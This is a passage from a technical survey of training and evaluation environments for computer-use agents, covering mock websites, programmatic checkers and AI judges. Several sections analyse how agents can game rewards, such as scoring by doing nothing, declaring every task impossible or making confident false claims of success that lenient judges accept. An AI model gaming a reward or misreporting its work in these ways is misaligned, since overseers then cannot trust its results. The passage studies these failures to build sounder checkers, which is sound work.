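Their checkers also award partial credit for steps along the way, such as submitting a search or adding an item to the cart. Partial credit matters because GRPO gets no training signal from a group of rollouts with identical rewards. With four rollouts for each of 4,000 tasks, rewards differed on 767 tasks when partial credit was given, compared with 174 when only complete success counted.

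### A website as a finite-state machine

Wu and colleagues specify a website's logic as a finite-state machine before anyone writes its pages. The machine lists the site's possible states and the rules for moving between them. A state is a pair s = (p, σ), where p is the page and σ gives the values of the variables that matter there, such as the chosen size or the contents of the cart. Each action a has a precondition pre(s, a), which is 1 if the action is possible in that state and 0 otherwise, and an effect that determines the next state. In the simplest version, an impossible action leaves the state unchanged.

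A small shop like their add-to-cart example could have three pages (product, cart and confirmation) and two variables (size and cart). The agent starts on the product page with no size chosen and an empty cart, and its goal is to reach the confirmation page with a medium shirt.

| Action | Precondition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Choose S, or choose M | On the product page | The size becomes S or M |
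| Add to cart | On the product page, with a size chosen | The cart holds a shirt of that size |
| Open cart | On the product page | Moves to the cart page and keeps the contents of the cart |
| Place order | On the cart page, with a shirt in the cart | Moves to the confirmation page and keeps the contents of the cart |

A program can find solutions by breadth-first search, which explores every state one action away from the start, then every new state two actions away, and so on. In the first round, it can choose S, choose M, or open the empty cart, but it can't add to the cart because that action's precondition isn't met. In the second round, one branch adds a medium shirt to the cart. That branch opens the cart in the third round and places the order in the fourth, so the shortest solution is "choose M, add to cart, open cart, place order". The search needs no screenshots or judge because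 the machine already defines what each action does.

Coding agents then turn the machine into a working website, with a fixed sequence of clicks and keystrokes for each action. A browser replays every solution, and Wu and colleagues discard those in which a step fails. This gave them 11,663 solutions on 29 websites, at about $0.04 per solution. Many were near-duplicates, so they kept 1,215 for training. The training set consists of individual steps from these solutions, so the agent learned from worked examples rather than by exploring the websites.

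### Wrapping existing software

*Gym-Anything* (2026) turns existing software into environments rather than building copies of it. A configuration file and three setup scripts that run in order define each environment, and a shared library supplies screenshots and passes on clicks and keystrokes across operating systems. An AI agent writes the scripts and collects evidence that they work, such as screenshots and logs. A second agent checks this evidence against quality checklists and sends back corrections. The software ranges from image editors to business systems that need several containers.

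Wang and colleagues count 193 environments and 7,277 tasks in *Gym-Anything*, compared with 110 environments and 32,112 tasks in CUA-Gym. *Gym-Anything* gets its rewards from an AI judge, possibly because real programs store their data in many different ways and have no common call for reading it. The method also needs software that the designer can install, so it doesn't help with Gmail.

### Do the skills transfer?

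Training on a copy is useful only if the agent can then use the real software. The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents completed before and after training in these environments.

| Training by | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | 149 tasks in live WeChat mini-apps | 36.9 | 42.3 |
| Wu and colleagues | WebVoyager, nine live sites | 5.6 | 27.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Online-Mind2Web, live sites | 23.0 | 28.7 |
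| Zhang and colleagues | OSWorld-Verified, mostly desktop programs | 24.5 | 31.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues | MobileWorld, phone tasks | 6.4 | 10.3 |
| Wang and colleagues, smaller model | WebArena, website clones | 40.8 | 44.5 |
| Wang and colleagues, larger model | WebArena, website clones | 54.0 | 56.0 |

Cao and colleagues trained one agent on copies of apps and another in the real apps, which makes their study the most direct comparison of the two. They report that training on copies gave a relative improvement of 14.54 percent over the base model and 3.27 percent over training in the real apps. Of the 149 tasks, the base model completed 55, the agent trained in real apps 61 and the agent trained on copies 63. A lead of two tasks is no evidence that training on copies works better. The scoring during training also differed, because an AI judge scored the rollouts in the real apps and program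 code scored those in the copies. When the same kind of AI judge scored the rollouts in both, the agent trained on copies completed 62 tasks.

A tie in training results still favors copies, because they are much faster. One interaction took 0.42 seconds in a copy and 4.81 seconds in the real app. A whole rollout was only about twice as fast, at 6 minutes instead of 14, because the agent's model also needs time to choose each action.

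The reported saving of more than $28,000 per epoch (here, 12 rollouts of each of about 1,000 tasks) is an estimate. Nearly all of it comes from not renting phones at $0.17 a minute, while the AI judge would cost about $60. The calculation would be different for a laboratory that owned its phones.

The most impressive-looking gain, on WebVoyager, is probably due in part to the original model being a poor agent in general. The model scored 3.9 percent after training on eight examples, 17.6 percent after 256, and 27.4 percent after all 16,253. Training on 256 examples produced more than half of the gain, and so few examples can hardly teach a model much about how particular websites work.

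Zhang and colleagues' desktop results are more surprising, since their agent trained on websites. The gains were uneven. Success rose from 22.9 to 36.9 percent in Chrome and from 51.9 to 69.2 percent in GIMP, an image editor, but only from 11.7 to 12.8 percent in the spreadsheet program, and it barely changed in the presentation program. In the rollouts they examined, the main change was that the trained agent was more persistent. When the task was to switch a code editor's language to Arabic, the original model stopped after five steps because Arabic wasn't visible in the list, while the trained one kept trying other ways until it found it. That would fit the uneven gains, since persistence helps in any program but training on websites teaches little about spreadsheets.

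The CUA-Gym results on WebArena are weaker evidence about the live web than they first appear, because WebArena's sites are also clones. None of them is among the 94 mocks, so the agents did transfer what they had learned to new sites, but only to other copies. The gains can't all be credited to the mocks, since training also included real desktop programs and followed a warm-up in which the models imitated successful rollouts by a stronger one. Wang and colleagues trained each model only once, so the larger model's gain of about 16 of WebArena's 812 tasks could easily be noise. The smaller model gained about 30 tasks.

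### More environments or more data?

A designer with working copies must decide whether to build more or collect more data from the existing ones. Wang and colleagues compared these options using imitation learning, because reinforcement learning would have cost too much. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted tasks in the mock websites, and smaller student models learned from its successful rollouts, or trajectories. The three students fill three of the four cells in this table.

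| | 3,000 trajectories | 6,000 trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| **10 environments** | 300 per environment | No student |
| **80 environments** | 38 per environment | 75 per environment |

Increasing the number of environments from 10 to 80, with 3,000 trajectories, modestly improved results on OSWorld-Verified. Doubling the number of trajectories with 80 environments improved them substantially more. Wang and colleagues conclude that the additional environments yield gains "that trajectory volume alone cannot recover".

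The experiment can't support that conclusion because it didn't include a student trained on 6,000 trajectories from 10 environments. If that student had done as well as the one trained on 6,000 trajectories from 80 environments, volume alone would have been enough. It might instead have stopped improving because there was nothing new to learn from the ten environments, in which case diversity would have been essential. According to the chart's caption, the student with 80 environments and 6,000 trajectories beat the one with 10 and 3,000 despite having fewer trajectories per environment. But those two students differed in both the number of environments and the total amount of data, and the better one had twice as many trajectories overall.

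More environments helped a little when the amount of data stayed the same, and more data helped when there were many environments. These results don't establish which matters more, because one comparison multiplied the environments by eight and the other only doubled the trajectories. The test may also understate the value of diversity, because the students learned from websites and OSWorld-Verified consists mostly of desktop tasks. The results might differ with reinforcement learning.

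Cao and colleagues found steady improvement as they increased the number of environments from 240 to 480 to 969. Each environment contains exactly one task, so they can't separate the effect of more environments from the effect of more tasks either.

### What only live sites offer

A large set of copies can be less varied than its size suggests. Zhang and colleagues start from screenshots of real sites because, they warn, language models tend to repeat the same task patterns and visual styles. The live web is also far larger. Wu and colleagues compare one collection of recordings from real websites, which covers 70,117 pages, with their own, which covers 875. Mocks also stay fixed once they are generated, while real sites change.

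Real sites also put obstacles in the agent's way. Cao and colleagues found that tasks sometimes took more steps in the real apps than in the copies because of pop-ups and loading screens. Designers could easily simulate some obstacles in a copy, such as a login page with a test account, a slow response or an occasional server error, and a stored seed would make each one repeatable. CAPTCHAs and other defences against bots are harder to imitate because companies keep changing them. It also isn't obvious that an agent should learn to get past them rather than hand over to the user.

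Projects such as WebGym train agents on live software, which is possible for those who can pay for it and accept an AI judge. Cao and colleagues' agent also improved in the real apps, by six tasks over the base model. But the evidence so far shows no clear training advantage for the extra cost, and copies avoid the risk of sending thousands of unwanted orders and messages to real people.

Testing has different needs from training. OSWorld 2.0 hosts its own websites, which makes its results easier to reproduce, but a good score on copies doesn't establish that an agent can handle an expired login or a page that never finishes loading. Running agents on a few hundred live tasks with reversible effects would test this at a small fraction of the cost of live training.

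## How can a program check that the task was done?

A mock application returns its whole state in one call, while the state of real software is spread across many places. A spreadsheet program keeps its data in a file, a browser keeps cookies in a database, and an unsent email may exist only in an open window. Somebody has to find out where each program keeps its state before a checker can read it.

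### What a checker can read

Xie and colleagues developed OSWorld's checkers separately for each application. For most office tasks, the checker opens the finished document with a Python library, such as openpyxl for spreadsheets. If the library doesn't cover a property, the checker parses the XML inside the file. Checkers for the email program Thunderbird read its profile folder, and those for the video player VLC can query its built-in web interface. For VS Code, a code editor, Xie and colleagues wrote an extension that reports the editor's internal settings. Checkers for Chrome read web pages through Playwright, a library that controls browsers.

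The table below gives an example of each kind of state, taken from OSWorld, CUA-Gym and the 1,000 automatically generated desktop tasks described in *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026). Two of the OSWorld examples appear in a review of the benchmark by Epoch AI, a research organisation.

| Kind of state | Example task | What the checker reads |
|---|---|---|
| File | Rename a sheet, copy it and move the copy | Sheet names and cell contents in the saved workbook |
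| Browser data | Remove any cookies that Amazon has saved | Chrome's cookies, none of which may belong to amazon.com |
| Database | Tag three photos and give them star ratings | Tables in the photo program's databases |
| Application settings | Make VS Code treat `*.config` files as JSON | The editor's `settings.json` file |
| Page contents | Find the cheapest New York hotel for next weekend | Particular elements of the final web page |
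| Open window | Add recipients to a drafted email | The accessibility tree of the window, since the email is still unsent |
| Returned answer | Calculate the "medium price" in a table and save it in `result.txt` | The number in that file |

An instruction that asks for an answer should specify where to put it, as the last example does. Some OSWorld instructions are less clear. In one, a user complains that Chrome always opens funbrain.com and asks "What should I do?" An agent that explains which setting to change has answered the question, but as Epoch AI points out, the benchmark requires the agent to make the change itself.

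### Fetching a result and comparing it

OSWorld's checkers typically fetch a result from the virtual machine, obtain an expected value, and pass both to a comparison function. In the bookkeeping task mentioned earlier, the agent enters a folder of receipts into a workbook. Shortened, the part of the configuration file that defines its checker looks like this:

```json
"evaluator": {
  "postconfig": [{"type": "activate_window", "...": "..."}],
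  "result":   {"type": "vm_file",
               "path": "/home/user/Desktop/my_bookkeeping.xlsx"},
  "expected": {"type": "cloud_file", "path": "..."},
  "func": "compare_table",
  "options": {"rules": [{"type": "sheet_fuzzy", "...": "..."}]}
}
```

The `postconfig` steps run after the agent stops, and one of them brings the workbook's window to the front. The `result` entry copies the agent's workbook out of the virtual machine. The `expected` entry downloads a golden workbook, which has the receipts entered correctly. `compare_table` then compares the two workbooks under the listed rules, which specify the cells to check and how closely they must match.

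The expected value can also be a rule instead of a file. The Amazon task needs no golden copy of the browser, because the checker only has to confirm that no cookie from that domain remains. Unlike a rule, which can accept many states, a golden file describes only one, and it may be wrong. In the "medium price" task, the stored answer is 24.93, but Epoch AI calculated 25.27, so an agent that did the calculation correctly would fail.

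A checker that reads files also has to deal with unsaved work. OSWorld saves some files after the agent stops, a CUA-Gym sample script presses Ctrl+S before it reads the workbook, and OpenComputer attempts a final save where this matters. An agent that forgets to save often isn't penalized, which is sensible if saving isn't part of the task. But one OpenComputer task tells the agent to save a workbook of sales commissions and then checks that it is saved. The automatic save could satisfy that check even if the agent never saved the workbook.

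### OpenComputer's inspection endpoints

Wei and colleagues keep the code that reads an application's state separate from the individual tasks. For each of 33 applications, an AI agent writes a program with inspection endpoints, commands that each report or test one kind of state. The applications have 17.7 endpoints on average, or about 580 in total. Each endpoint uses the most reliable source available, such as the browser's debugging interface, LibreOffice's programming interface, a database, a saved file, or D-Bus, the system that Linux programs use to exchange messages.

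The checker for a task is then a list of commands, 6.9 on average, and the reward is the share of checks that pass:

R = N_pass / N_total

In one task, the agent has to create three nested collections in Zotero, a reference manager, with "Object Detection" inside "Vision" and "Vision" inside "Papers". The five listed checks test whether each collection exists and whether the two inner ones have the right parent. An agent that created all three side by side would pass three of the five checks and score 0.6.

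The AI model proposes tasks without access to the list of endpoints, so it isn't limited to tasks that are already easy to check. If a task depends on state that a program could read but no endpoint exposes, the system adds an endpoint. Wei and colleagues still left 17 generated tasks out of the benchmark because a program couldn't reliably check at least one condition in each. In the diagram editor Draw.io, for example, code can find the boxes and arrows but may not be able to determine whether an arrow connects the right two boxes.

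Because these checkers read only the final state, they can score agents that use different interfaces. On 343 suitable tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 73.0 percent of the time through the graphical interface and 67.2 percent from the command line. It took 622 seconds per task through the graphical interface and 141 from the command line.

A checker that reads an application's internal state depends on how the application stores its data. In a task with darktable, a photo program, an agent correctly tagged and rated three images, but four of the checker's ten checks failed. The checker queried `library.db` for the tag definitions, which darktable now keeps in `data.db`. The query returned an error, and the checker counted it as the agent's failure. A better checker would report separately that it couldn't read the state, so that the training program could discard the rollout instead of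 giving it a low reward.

An automatic procedure later repaired this error and others like it. After the repairs, the checkers agreed with human reviewers on 113 of 120 tasks.

### A checker for the expenses task

In the expenses task, the agent must put the total of B2 to B11 in cell B12 and save a PDF of the sheet to the Desktop. The simplest checker tests whether the PDF exists.

```
score = 1 if exists("Desktop/expenses.pdf") else 0
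```

A check that only looks for the file would pass an empty one with the right name. CUA-Gym forbids its reward scripts from giving credit just because a file exists, but checking slightly more may not help much. In the task that ends with a five-slide presentation, Wang and colleagues award 0.15 if the exported PDF exists and has five pages, so five blank pages would earn it. The expenses checker should read the text of the PDF and look for the ten amounts and the total.

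The next version also checks the total in the workbook.

```
book = load_workbook("expenses.xlsx")
total_ok = (book["B12"] == 1240.50)
```

A check that uses the openpyxl library to compare the cell with 1240.50 rejects the correct answer, `=SUM(B2:B11)`, because openpyxl doesn't calculate formulas and returns the formula's text. The same check wrongly passes an agent that types the number by hand.

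The guide that CUA-Gym gives its checker-writing agents warns about this. Loading the workbook with `data_only=True` returns the last result that a spreadsheet program calculated and saved, but hides the formula, so a checker that needs both the formula and the result must load the file twice. The saved result may also be missing, for example if a script wrote the formula and no spreadsheet program has opened the file since.

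The checker still needs a rule for which formulas to accept. Accepting anything that starts with an equals sign would let `=1240.50` pass. Requiring the exact text `=SUM(B2:B11)` would reject `=SUM(B$2:B$11)`, or the ten cells joined by plus signs. A more reliable check would put ten new amounts into a copy of the workbook, recalculate it in Calc, and test whether B12 shows the new sum. But the checker would then have to run another program, which CUA-Gym bans in its reward scripts because the results may not be reproducible and are easy to fake.

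The agent may produce a correct formula and PDF but still damage the data. For example, if it sorts column B by size, the total stays the same, but any descriptions in column A no longer match the amounts. The checker should therefore also test that B2 to B11 are unchanged. The obvious way is to make this a third condition worth a third of the score.

```
score = (unchanged + total_ok + pdf_ok) / 3
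```

But an agent that does nothing leaves the amounts unchanged and earns 0.33. An agent that tries the task and accidentally overwrites an amount can earn less, so training on this reward could teach an agent that it is safer not to try.

OpenComputer's scoring rule seems to have this problem in places. In one task, the agent must arrange a piano piece for four instruments in the music editor MuseScore. Wei and colleagues list nine checks, including whether the original file still exists and whether the score still has four measures in 4/4 time. Both are true at the start, so if these nine were the complete set, an agent that did nothing would earn 0.22.

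A condition that is already true should be a gate, a factor of 0 or 1 that multiplies the rest of the score. It earns nothing when it holds, and it cancels everything when it doesn't. With that change, the checker becomes:

```
save_open_workbook()

formulas = load("expenses.xlsx")                  # what the cells contain
values   = load("expenses.xlsx", data_only=True)  # what Calc calculated

gate = 1 if values[B2:B11] == ORIGINAL_AMOUNTS else 0

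total_ok = close(values[B12], 1240.50)
           and follows_new_amounts(formulas[B12])

pdf_ok = pdf_shows("Desktop/expenses.pdf",
                   ORIGINAL_AMOUNTS + [1240.50])

score = gate * (0.5 * total_ok + 0.5 * pdf_ok)
```

`close` allows for rounding, `follows_new_amounts` runs the test on a copy of the workbook, and `pdf_shows` searches the PDF's text for the numbers. The table compares this score with the earlier average of three conditions.

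| End state | Gate | Total | PDF | Average of three | Gated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing done | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 × (0 + 0) = 0 |
| 1240.50 typed by hand, sheet exported | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 × (0 + 0.5) = 0.5 |
| Column B sorted, then formula added and sheet exported | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0 |
| Everything done correctly | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 1 |

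The average gives the typed number and the sorted column the same score, although only the sorted column damages the user's data. The gate scores them differently, but it protects only the cells it names, so an agent that deleted another sheet would still get a full score.

The designer also chooses the weights. The formula and the PDF each have a weight of 0.5 here, but a designer who cared mainly about the formula could give it 0.8.

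### Exact and tolerant matching

Depending on the cell's number format, the PDF may show the total as 1240.5, 1240.50 or 1,240.50. A search for one exact format would reject correct work, so the checker should convert the text to numbers before comparing them. It should also allow a difference of up to half a cent, because computers store most decimal fractions only approximately. A tolerance of 1 percent would be too large, because it comes to 12.41 and a total that left out an expense of 9.00 would pass.

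Epoch AI found OSWorld checkers that reject correct work and others that accept bad work. One task calls for rental cars available "from the 10th to the 11th of next month", but the checker also requires the pickup and return times to be 12 PM, which is not in the instruction. Another task is to zoom out "a little bit" from a spreadsheet at 260 percent, and the checker accepts any lower zoom, including an unusable 10 percent. The checker for the New York hotel task finds elements by their exact position in the page's structure, so no agent can pass if TripAdvisor rearranges the page. Epoch AI estimates that about 10 percent of OSWorld tasks have serious errors, including errors in the instructions as well as the checkers.

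A single checker can be both too strict and too lenient. In the CUA-Gym task about employee numbers, the agent has to pad each number to five digits with the TEXT function. The checker's first two components, together worth 0.7, require a formula that begins with TEXT and contains "00000". The third, worth 0.3, only requires each cell to refer to the matching cell in column A. Suppose an agent writes `=IF(A2="","",TEXT(A2,"00000"))` and the equivalent in the rows below. This pads every number correctly and leaves blank rows blank, but it earns only 0.3 because the formula begins with IF. An agent that writes `=A2`, which copies the number without padding it, also earns 0.3.

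The sample checker for CUA-Gym's imitation chat program, described earlier, is more lenient. It gives 0.25 for a message without checking the text, so "Lunch?" would earn the same credit as the announcement the user asked for. The sample is meant to show the format and leaves out further conditions, but agents that write checkers from such samples may copy this omission. The checker could avoid the problem by reading the new value, which is already in the list of differences.

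A task with many valid answers, such as making a presentation, is harder to check. CUA-Gym's checker for the five-slide deck looks for specific content instead of comparing the deck with a reference deck. One component requires the methodology slide to mention 28 customers and 12 internal stakeholders, and another requires a table with all ten proposed features and their vote counts. The agent can otherwise design the slides as it likes. A checker like this accepts many good presentations, but also some bad ones, since a slide can contain the right numbers in unreadable type.

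The alternative is to make the instruction narrower. "Zoom out to 100 percent" has one right answer and is easy to check, but it no longer tests whether the agent understands "a little bit". Designers have to make this trade-off for each task. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), the successor to OSWorld, uses tolerant checks where the range of valid outputs is limited. Otherwise, it usually tightens the instruction or removes the task.

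### Tasks that can't be done

Thirty of OSWorld's 369 tasks, or about 8 percent, ask for something the software can't do, so the right response is to refuse. Sometimes the developers dropped the feature, and sometimes the user whose question inspired the task imagined a feature that never existed. The reward for these tasks depends on what the agent declares rather than on the computer's final state. The agent earns full reward for choosing FAIL and zero for anything else.

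A check that passes when the agent declares an impossible task impossible is simple to write, but agents can also satisfy it for the wrong reason. An agent that immediately declared every OSWorld task impossible would score 8.1 percent, more than GPT-4V scored from screenshots. This may be partly why the prompt that Xie and colleagues gave their agents said not to choose FAIL easily. The check also can't distinguish an agent that searched the menus and found no such feature from one that got stuck.

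A designer could make the check stricter by asking the agent why the task is impossible and comparing its answer with the known reason. The designer could also pair each impossible task with a similar possible one, so that an agent that always gives up passes only half the tasks. A gate would be useful too, since an agent that rearranges the user's files before declaring failure should not get full reward.

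### Binary and partial scores

Partial credit matters more when tasks are long. The 108 tasks in *OSWORLD 2.0* take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with roughly two minutes for those in the original OSWorld. They use desktop programs and 31 self-hosted web services, including email, banking and team chat, whose final states a checker can read.

In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim. The receipts are in a mailbox, the charges are in a bank account, and the employee's details are in an earlier claim. An email that arrives while the agent is working changes what the claim should contain. Some of the evidence also conflicts, so the agent should ask the user about the conflict. A simulated user answers such questions from a fixed set of facts.

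With binary scoring, an agent that prepared the whole claim but missed the final confirmation would score zero, the same as one that never opened the mailbox. *OSWORLD 2.0* therefore uses an average of 27.25 checkpoints per task. It checks them all against the final state, regardless of the order in which the agent met them, so different routes can earn full credit. The paper describes the original OSWorld as pass or fail, although Xie and colleagues' reward function also allowed values between 0 and 1 for partly achieved goals.

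In the next table, the completion rate is the share of tasks that an agent finished in full, and the partial score is the average credit over all tasks. The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming that a completed task earns full credit. The OSWORLD 2.0 results are from June 2026. In those tests, agents had a limit of 500 steps and could combine several actions in one step.

| Benchmark and agent | Tasks completed (%) | Average partial score (%) | Average partial score on unfinished tasks (%) |
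|---|---|---|---|
| OpenComputer, GPT-5.4 | 68.3 | 88.4 | 63 |
| OpenComputer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.4 | 76.6 | 34 |
| OpenComputer, Qwen-3.5-27B | 32.3 | 59.4 | 40 |
| OSWORLD 2.0, Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6 | 54.8 | 43 |
| OSWORLD 2.0, Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2 | 48.9 | 38 |
| OSWORLD 2.0, GPT-5.5 | 13.0 | 49.5 | 42 |

The best agent in the June tests of OSWORLD 2.0 completed about a fifth of the tasks but earned 54.8 percent of the available credit. Reporting only the credit would make the agent look far more useful than it was, since a user who needs a claim filed gains little from one that is 90 percent complete.

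Agents can also rank differently by partial score than by number of tasks completed. GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 but completed fewer tasks. On OpenComputer, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were four points apart in completed tasks, but their partial scores differed by almost twelve. GPT-5.4 tended to get much closer to finishing the tasks it failed.

A partial score depends on how the designer divides the task into checks, so it doesn't measure how much of the work an agent has done. Splitting one easy step into three raises the score of every agent that can do that step. Giving credit for conditions that are true from the start also raises scores. This may partly explain why GUI-OWL-1.5-8B, the weakest agent tested on OpenComputer, had an average reward of 27.8 percent but completed only 5.7 percent of the tasks.

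Binary scoring avoids these problems, but it is much more sensitive to errors in the checker. Suppose each of 27 checkpoints has a 1 percent chance of wrongly rejecting correct work. If the errors are independent, binary scoring would fail about 24 percent of perfect rollouts (1 − 0.99²⁷). With partial credit, a perfect rollout would lose about 1 percent of its score on average. Real errors probably cluster, as in the darktable task, where one mistake caused four failed checks, so fewer perfect rollouts would fail.

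A program also cannot evaluate some checkpoints, such as whether an edited photo looks as the user asked or whether an email suits the situation. For these, *OSWORLD 2.0* uses an AI judge with a checklist of yes-or-no questions. Judges determine 11.53 percent of the total score, and no more than half of the score on any one task.

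## How reliable are AI models as judges of success?

*OSWORLD 2.0* uses AI judges only for what code can't check, but many training projects let a judge decide the whole reward. A judge is an AI model that reads a record of the rollout and returns a verdict. Designers use one when the agent works on a live website whose database they can't read, when the result is visual or open-ended, or when there are too many tasks to write checkers for. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) adds the case of stored rollouts whose virtual machine no longer exists, so a checker has nothing to inspect.

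Using AI models to judge success goes back to projects such as DigiRL (2024) and WebRL (2024). DigiRL's judge checked the screens one by one until one seemed to meet the goal, while WebRL trained its own judge.

### What a judge reads and what it misses

Judges differ mainly in how much of the rollout they read. WebVoyager, the benchmark on live websites, has its own judge, and Online-Mind2Web has one called WebJudge. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compare both with their own judge, the Universal Verifier, which uses a rubric, a list of criteria written for each task.

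| Judge | Screenshots | Text | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | All, or the last 30 of a longer rollout | The agent's final answer | No |
| WebJudge | Those it rates most relevant to the task | Every action | No |
| Standard setup in OSReward | The last five | The agent's reasoning and action at every step | No |
| Universal Verifier | Those most relevant to each criterion | Every action and the final answer | Yes |

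None of these judges can see what never appeared on the screen. In the expenses task, the last screenshot may show 1,240.50 in B12, but if another cell is selected, it doesn't show whether B12 holds a formula. It also doesn't show whether the PDF was saved, because the export dialog closes without displaying the file and the spreadsheet window covers the Desktop where it should be. The action record helps by showing that the agent typed `=SUM(B2:B11)`, but it doesn't show whether the text went into the right cell. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that even people find some tasks hard to judge from screenshots alone, because the deciding evidence is in a file or a setting.

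### Why 90 percent accuracy may not be enough

A judge can be right in 90 percent of its verdicts and still be wrong about half of the rollouts it accepts. Suppose an agent succeeds in 10 percent of its rollouts, and the judge accepts 90 percent of the successes and 10 percent of the failures. Out of 1,000 rollouts, the judge accepts 90 of the 100 successes and 90 of the 900 failures.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Themis*, give the general formula. If p is the share of rollouts that succeed, ρ the share of successes that the judge accepts and α the share of failures that it accepts, then the share of positive verdicts that are correct, called precision, is

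precision = pρ / (pρ + (1 − p)α)

With the same judge, precision falls steeply as the tasks get harder for the agent.

| Rollouts that succeed | Successes accepted per 1,000 rollouts | Failures accepted per 1,000 rollouts | Positive verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 10% |
| 30% | 270 | 70 | 21% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 2% | 18 | 98 | 84% |

When 10 percent of rollouts succeed, the judge could accept only about 1.1 percent of failures if 90 percent of its positive verdicts are to be correct. An agent can still learn from a less precise judge if the judge accepts successes more often than failures, but the accepted failures get the same reward as real successes. Judges also tend to look better on benchmarks than they would in training on hard tasks, because benchmark designers usually include about as many successes as failures.

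### Testing 27 judges

Sun and colleagues built OSReward to compare AI judges' verdicts with people's. Annotators wrote about 1,500 instructions for tasks on websites, Windows, Ubuntu and Android, and other annotators removed the unclear ones, leaving about 800. Agents from four model families then attempted these tasks. Three annotators independently labelled each rollout after reading every screenshot, thought and action, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. This produced 1,019 labelled rollouts, 43 percent of them successful, and took roughly 800 hours.

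The 27 judges all received the same input and prompt. Sun and colleagues describe about 90 percent accuracy as a common working threshold for judges used in training, and only the strongest models came near it. The last column of the next table shows the result of the formula above for each judge's error rates, assuming that 10 percent of rollouts succeed.

| Judge | Accuracy (%) | Successes accepted (%) | Failures accepted (%) | Positive verdicts wrong if 10% succeed |
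|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7 | 91.1 | 11.1 | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7 | 97.5 | 19.7 | 65% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5 | 80.9 | 12.8 | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 81.0 | 96.8 | 31.0 | 74% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4 | 99.8 | 53.7 | 83% |

So the worked example was not a pessimistic one. The most accurate judge of the 27 has almost exactly the error rates it assumed.

Most of the judges were too lenient. Accepted failures outnumbered rejected successes by three to one across all judges, and by about two to one among the strongest. The benchmark contains 1.3 times as many failures as successes, which explains only a little of this imbalance. The typical mistake was accepting a task that the agent had left incomplete. A few judges were too strict, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, which rejected almost a fifth of the successes.

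On a harder subset of 284 rollouts, average accuracy fell to 52 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.7 percent, the same as a judge that rejects every rollout, since 70 percent of them had failed. Qwen3-VL-30B detected 1.5 percent of the failures. The subset consists mostly of rollouts on which the annotators had disagreed, so a large drop is unsurprising. The drop still matters because an agent in training may well produce more such rollouts as it improves and its failures become less obvious.

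Sun and colleagues then removed the agent's reasoning and actions from the judges' input, which lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average and changed 22.7 percent of verdicts. Whether the judge saw one screenshot or sixteen barely mattered. They conclude that judges rely more on the agent's account of events than on the screen, which would explain why they accept confident but false claims of success.

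That explanation is plausible, but the experiment only partly supports it. If the agent's claims were the main thing misleading the judges, removing its reasoning and keeping its actions should have made them more accurate. Instead, it made them 1.8 points less accurate. The reasoning evidently contains a lot of useful evidence along with the false claims.

Simple ways to improve a judge didn't help much. More reasoning before the verdict improved the weakest judges by a few points and the best hardly at all. A majority vote of the top three judges gained about one point over the best one, at several times the cost, because good judges tend to make the same mistakes. On 99 percent of rollouts, at least one judge in the pool was right, but voting doesn't reliably identify which one.

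Verdicts are also unstable. Rerunning the same judge on the same rollout, with some randomness in its output, changed 6 to 9 percent of verdicts. This hardly affects a benchmark average, because the changes mostly cancel out, but in training each changed verdict changes the reward for a particular rollout.

### What the verdicts cost

Judging all 1,019 rollouts once cost about $100 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $45 with GPT-5.5. Sun and colleagues estimate that judging a modest training run of 51,200 rollouts would cost about $4,000 with Opus and $2,300 with GPT-5.5, though the $100 figure implies closer to $5,000 for Opus. A run as long as CUA-Gym's, with 1,000 updates of 2,048 rollouts, would need about two million verdicts and cost about $90,000 to judge with GPT-5.5 at the same price per verdict.

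Their alternative is OS-Shepherd, a pair of smaller open models trained as judges. They had strong models judge a large collection of rollouts, kept those on which the verdicts nearly all agreed, and trained the small models on about 97,000 of the resulting examples. They then trained the models further with reinforcement learning on failures that look like successes. Judging with the smaller model, which has 9 billion parameters, would cost about $68 for the modest training run and $2,700 for the long one.

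After training, this model accepted 14 percent of the failures in OSReward, down from 40 percent, but the share of successes it accepted also fell, from 98.9 to 86.6 percent. The training labels came from other judges, so the agreement filter would not have removed mistakes that all of them made. Measured against human labels, the trained model was about as good as mid-priced commercial judges, but it may still have learned some of those shared mistakes. On the hard subset, it still accepted 42 percent of the failures.

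### Rubrics

A rubric replaces the question "did it succeed?" with several narrower ones. The Universal Verifier first writes its criteria from the instruction alone. It then rates every screenshot for relevance to each criterion, examines the most relevant screenshots for each, and scores the rubric. Finally, it decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. It is less likely to miss a brief confirmation in the middle of a long rollout than a judge that reads only the last few screens.

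The judge came to agree with people more during its development, and Rosset and colleagues attribute roughly half of that gain to better rubrics alone. Models writing rubrics often added requirements that the user never stated, which made the judge too strict. The rubrics in WebGym, a training set of nearly 300,000 tasks on live websites, were also too strict. Other rubrics penalized one mistake several times, because an early wrong choice made the agent fail every criterion that depended on it. When the model wrote the rubric and scored the rollout in one step, it tended to fit the criteria to what the agent had done, so Rosset and colleagues split the work into two steps.

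Some criteria apply only in certain circumstances. For example, a user might ask for organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if the organic ones are sold out. A rubric that requires both is impossible to satisfy. The Universal Verifier marks such criteria as conditional and drops the ones that turn out not to apply.

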